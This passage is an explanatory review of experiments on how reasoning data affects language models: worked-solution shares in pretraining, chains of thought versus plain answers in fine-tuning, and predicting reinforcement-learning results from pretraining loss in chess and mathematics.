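The best share of worked solutions was 20%, which raised the average probability of each token to about 20%, from 17% with none. Training on worked solutions alone gave disastrous results, partly because of repetition. The collection has only 277 million tokens, so the model went through it about 36 times and overfitted. Even at a 20% share, the model went through it about seven times. The best share was higher when there were more distinct solutions.

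Predicting someone else's solution is also easier than producing one. Huang and colleagues didn't measure accuracy or the effect of later post-training, so they can't rule out that the model may have learned mainly how worked solutions are phrased.

A further experiment kept the total amount of reasoning data fixed and varied when it was introduced. Introducing it 40% of the way through training raised perplexity slightly, from 5.72 to 5.88, while introducing it at 80% raised perplexity to 11.14. But the last fifth of training in the 80% run used only worked solutions, so the larger increase could come from the lack of other text rather than the delay.

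### Mid-training and mixed stages

Developers often introduce reasoning data in mid-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that this made later reinforcement learning more effective on artificial word problems. According to Huang and colleagues, the *OctoThinker* project (2025) found that mathematical data and long chains of thought in mid-training improved both the base model's reasoning and the results of later reinforcement learning.

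In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether the training stages need to be separate. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of text and 510 million tokens of material that included program-written solutions to reasoning puzzles. Usually, a model is trained on the text, then on the solutions, and then with reinforcement learning. They instead mixed solutions into the last part of pretraining and kept including them throughout reinforcement learning. For the same total computation, this produced a higher pass@1 and pass@16 than the usual sequence.

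Their method treats reinforcement learning as ordinary next-token training on the model's own correct answers. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed, each correct answer gets a weight of 16/4 = 4 and each wrong one gets zero. The same loss applies to web text, worked solutions and the model's own attempts, so the training stages differ only in their mixture of data. Whether a skill came from "pretraining" or "post-training" therefore depends partly on where the developers divide the stages.

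### Chains of thought compared with plain answers

A stronger model usually writes the reasoning data, so models trained on it may benefit more from the stronger model's knowledge than from the reasoning steps. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Scale or Reason?* by having one teacher, Qwen3-235B, answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on either the plain answers or the answers with chains of thought. The table shows accuracy on questions without multiple-choice options, after training on 1.3 million general prompts.

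| Model size | Mathematics, plain answers | Mathematics, with chains | General, plain answers | General, with chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 24.9 | 41.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 60.5 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 52.2 | 64.7 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 56.4 | 70.4 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 66.1 | 74.2 |

Training on chains of thought gave better results than training on plain answers in every row. In mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on chains of thought beat a 14-billion-parameter model trained on plain answers. Across both training sets and all question types, chains of thought gave better results in 28 of 40 comparisons. Most of the worse results came when the researchers trained on 300,000 mathematical prompts and tested on general questions. In that setting, the smallest model's accuracy on open-ended questions was 8.2%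 with chains of thought and 31.8% with plain answers.

The control isn't perfect. The teacher probably answers more questions correctly with its reasoning mode on, so the students that learned from reasoning chains probably also saw more correct answers.

Chains of thought are also 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers, so training on them takes more computation. When Boizard and colleagues compared models by training computation instead of size, those trained on plain answers usually did better. In open-ended mathematics, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on plain answers matched a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on chains, with 1.6 times less training computation. Training on chains became competitive only on open-ended questions, and mainly from seven billion parameters upwards.

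These costs evidently leave out pretraining, since the larger model could hardly be cheaper if they included it. The comparison is useful to a developer who already has base models of several sizes. The comparison at equal size is better evidence about what the training text teaches, because a larger model also differs in what it knew beforehand.

Training on a mixture worked well here too. When only the last 25% of the training examples contained chains, the models got most of the benefit at a much lower cost.

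### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning mostly elicits what a model learned in pretraining, a measurement at the end of pretraining should predict how well the model performs after reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, without ordinary language.

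For supervised fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues created chains of thought written in moves. A pretrained model proposed several continuations of a puzzle, and a program merged these into a tree, wrote out its branches one after another and added the correct solution. In reinforcement learning, a model earned a reward only if it played every move of the solution correctly. The researchers ran this stage on models of four sizes, up to 680 million parameters, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining.

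Pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the moves in new human games, ranked the models' later puzzle scores almost perfectly. The rank correlation was 0.93 for a small amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 for a large amount. Models that had read more games also improved faster. The researchers combined the two effects in one equation:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(C / C₀)

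C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, and it grows with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. The equation holds only while scores are well below their ceiling.

That result is for single-attempt scores. With 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often a better use of the same computation. Yue and colleagues had found much the same in mathematics.

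To see whether the pattern extends to language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They gave 14 checkpoints from that run the same SFT and reinforcement learning. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again reached higher final scores, and those pretrained for longer improved faster. Pretraining loss could predict the final scores even if pretraining isn't the source of the ability, because a better pretrained model might also be better at learning new things.

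Both experiments varied the amount of training text, and neither compared reasoning data with general text. In the mathematical experiment, the checkpoints trained on more text had probably been trained on more reasoning data too. About 30% of the corpus came from Dolma 3, the mid-training data for the open model Olmo 3, and according to Huang and colleagues, that mid-training included instructions and chains of thought.

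Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Echo Chamber: RL Post-training Amplifies Behaviors Learned in Pretraining*. Huang and colleagues point out that this work varied the composition of the training data and the number of tokens together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### What reinforcement learning did to the choice of moves

A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of each before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three, and training made it more likely. On hard puzzles, training more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred, which helps explain why the scores for 16 attempts barely rose.

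They also tested whether reinforcement learning had simply sharpened the model's preferences, as Karan and Du's power sampling does. If it had, a single exponent α would describe the change at every position. The best value of α fitted only moderately well and varied a great deal from position to position.

Sampling can find a single move that has a probability of 4%, but a model would solve a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row only about once in 16,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning could therefore make a puzzle solvable in practice by raising the probability of moves that were each already latent by sampling. The comparison also started from the model after SFT, which had already been trained on puzzle solutions, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning adds to SFT, not to pretraining alone.

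### How large were the models?

None of these experiments comes close to 300 billion parameters.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Largest model compared |
|---|---|---|
| Boizard and colleagues | Chains of thought or plain answers in SFT | 14 billion |
| Akter and colleagues | Reasoning data as 20% of pretraining, or none | 8 billion |
| Shen and colleagues, mathematics | Amount of pretraining | 1 billion |
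| Shen and colleagues, chess | Amount of pretraining and model size | 680 million |
| Huang and colleagues, mathematics | Share of worked solutions in pretraining | 150 million |
| Song and colleagues | Separate or mixed training stages | 124 million |

The largest model in the table has less than a twentieth of the parameters in the Hacker News claim, and it's not obvious how to extrapolate to that size from Boizard and colleagues' results. In open-ended mathematics, the advantage of reasoning chains was about 21 points at both 7 and 14 billion parameters, but on general open-ended questions it shrank from 23.5 points at 1.5 billion to 8.1 at 14 billion.

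High scores from larger reasoning models don't show on their own how much the reasoning data helped. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1, which has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion at a time, scored 97.0% on AIME 2025. Measuring the reasoning data's contribution to that score would require training a second model of the same size without that data, which would be extremely expensive.

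Microsoft AI trained this model without distillation from other companies' models, so strong reasoning does not depend on copying another developer's system. By contrast, stronger models wrote much of the reasoning data in the smaller experiments, including Akter and colleagues' long chains. A model trained on such data may gain some of the teacher's knowledge as well as a habit of reasoning. The chess experiments mostly avoid this problem because a pretrained model of the same kind wrote the chains, although the correct solutions came from outside. With the same number of puzzles, SFT that included the chains gave larger models a higher pass@16 than SFT on the solutions alone.

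Most of the gains are also in mathematics, science and code, the subjects that make up most of the reasoning data. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, compares released reasoning models with their instruction-tuned counterparts in a wider but less controlled way. The reasoning versions usually did better, but in the Ministral family they did worse on almost every test. The cause is unclear because the two versions of a model can differ in much more than their reasoning data.

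### Is this evidence against latent reasoning?

The user who mentioned 300 billion parameters was replying to a comment that placed latent reasoning in the model, and wrote that it is partly latent "in the structure of language itself". The experiments with reasoning data count against the idea that general text alone supplies all the reasoning a model needs. Akter and colleagues' models had the same size, were trained on the same number of tokens and received the same SFT, yet the one without reasoning data ended up far behind in mathematics. It could still solve some problems, scoring 60% on GSM8K before any post-training, but the other models had learned something from worked solutions that it had not.

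The results are consistent with the idea that pretraining supplies the ability and later training elicits it. In Akter and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning data was part of pretraining. The baseline didn't catch up even with twice the SFT, which suggests that post-training depends heavily on what a model learned in pretraining. Boizard and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because they added the chains of thought after pretraining. SFT on those chains might have taught the models new methods or elicited methods they had already learned, and final accuracy doesn't show which.

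A base model may have been trained on reasoning data as well as web text, though researchers often treat it as trained on web text alone. Huang and colleagues note that Nemotron 3 Nano's developers included SFT-style examples in pretraining, just as Olmo 3's developers included chains of thought in mid-training. Olmo3-32B, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted with such a short program, had therefore presumably been trained on many worked solutions beforehand, as had the base model behind R1-Zero. When a small update succeeds on such a model, the ability it brings out may come from ordinary text, purpose-made reasoning data, or both.

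Akter and colleagues' four pretrained models differ only in their pretraining data, so giving each one the same tiny update would help show where the ability that such updates elicit comes from. If the update improved all four about equally, general text would probably be enough to supply that ability. If it improved only the models pretrained on reasoning data, the ability would be one that developers had deliberately trained into them.
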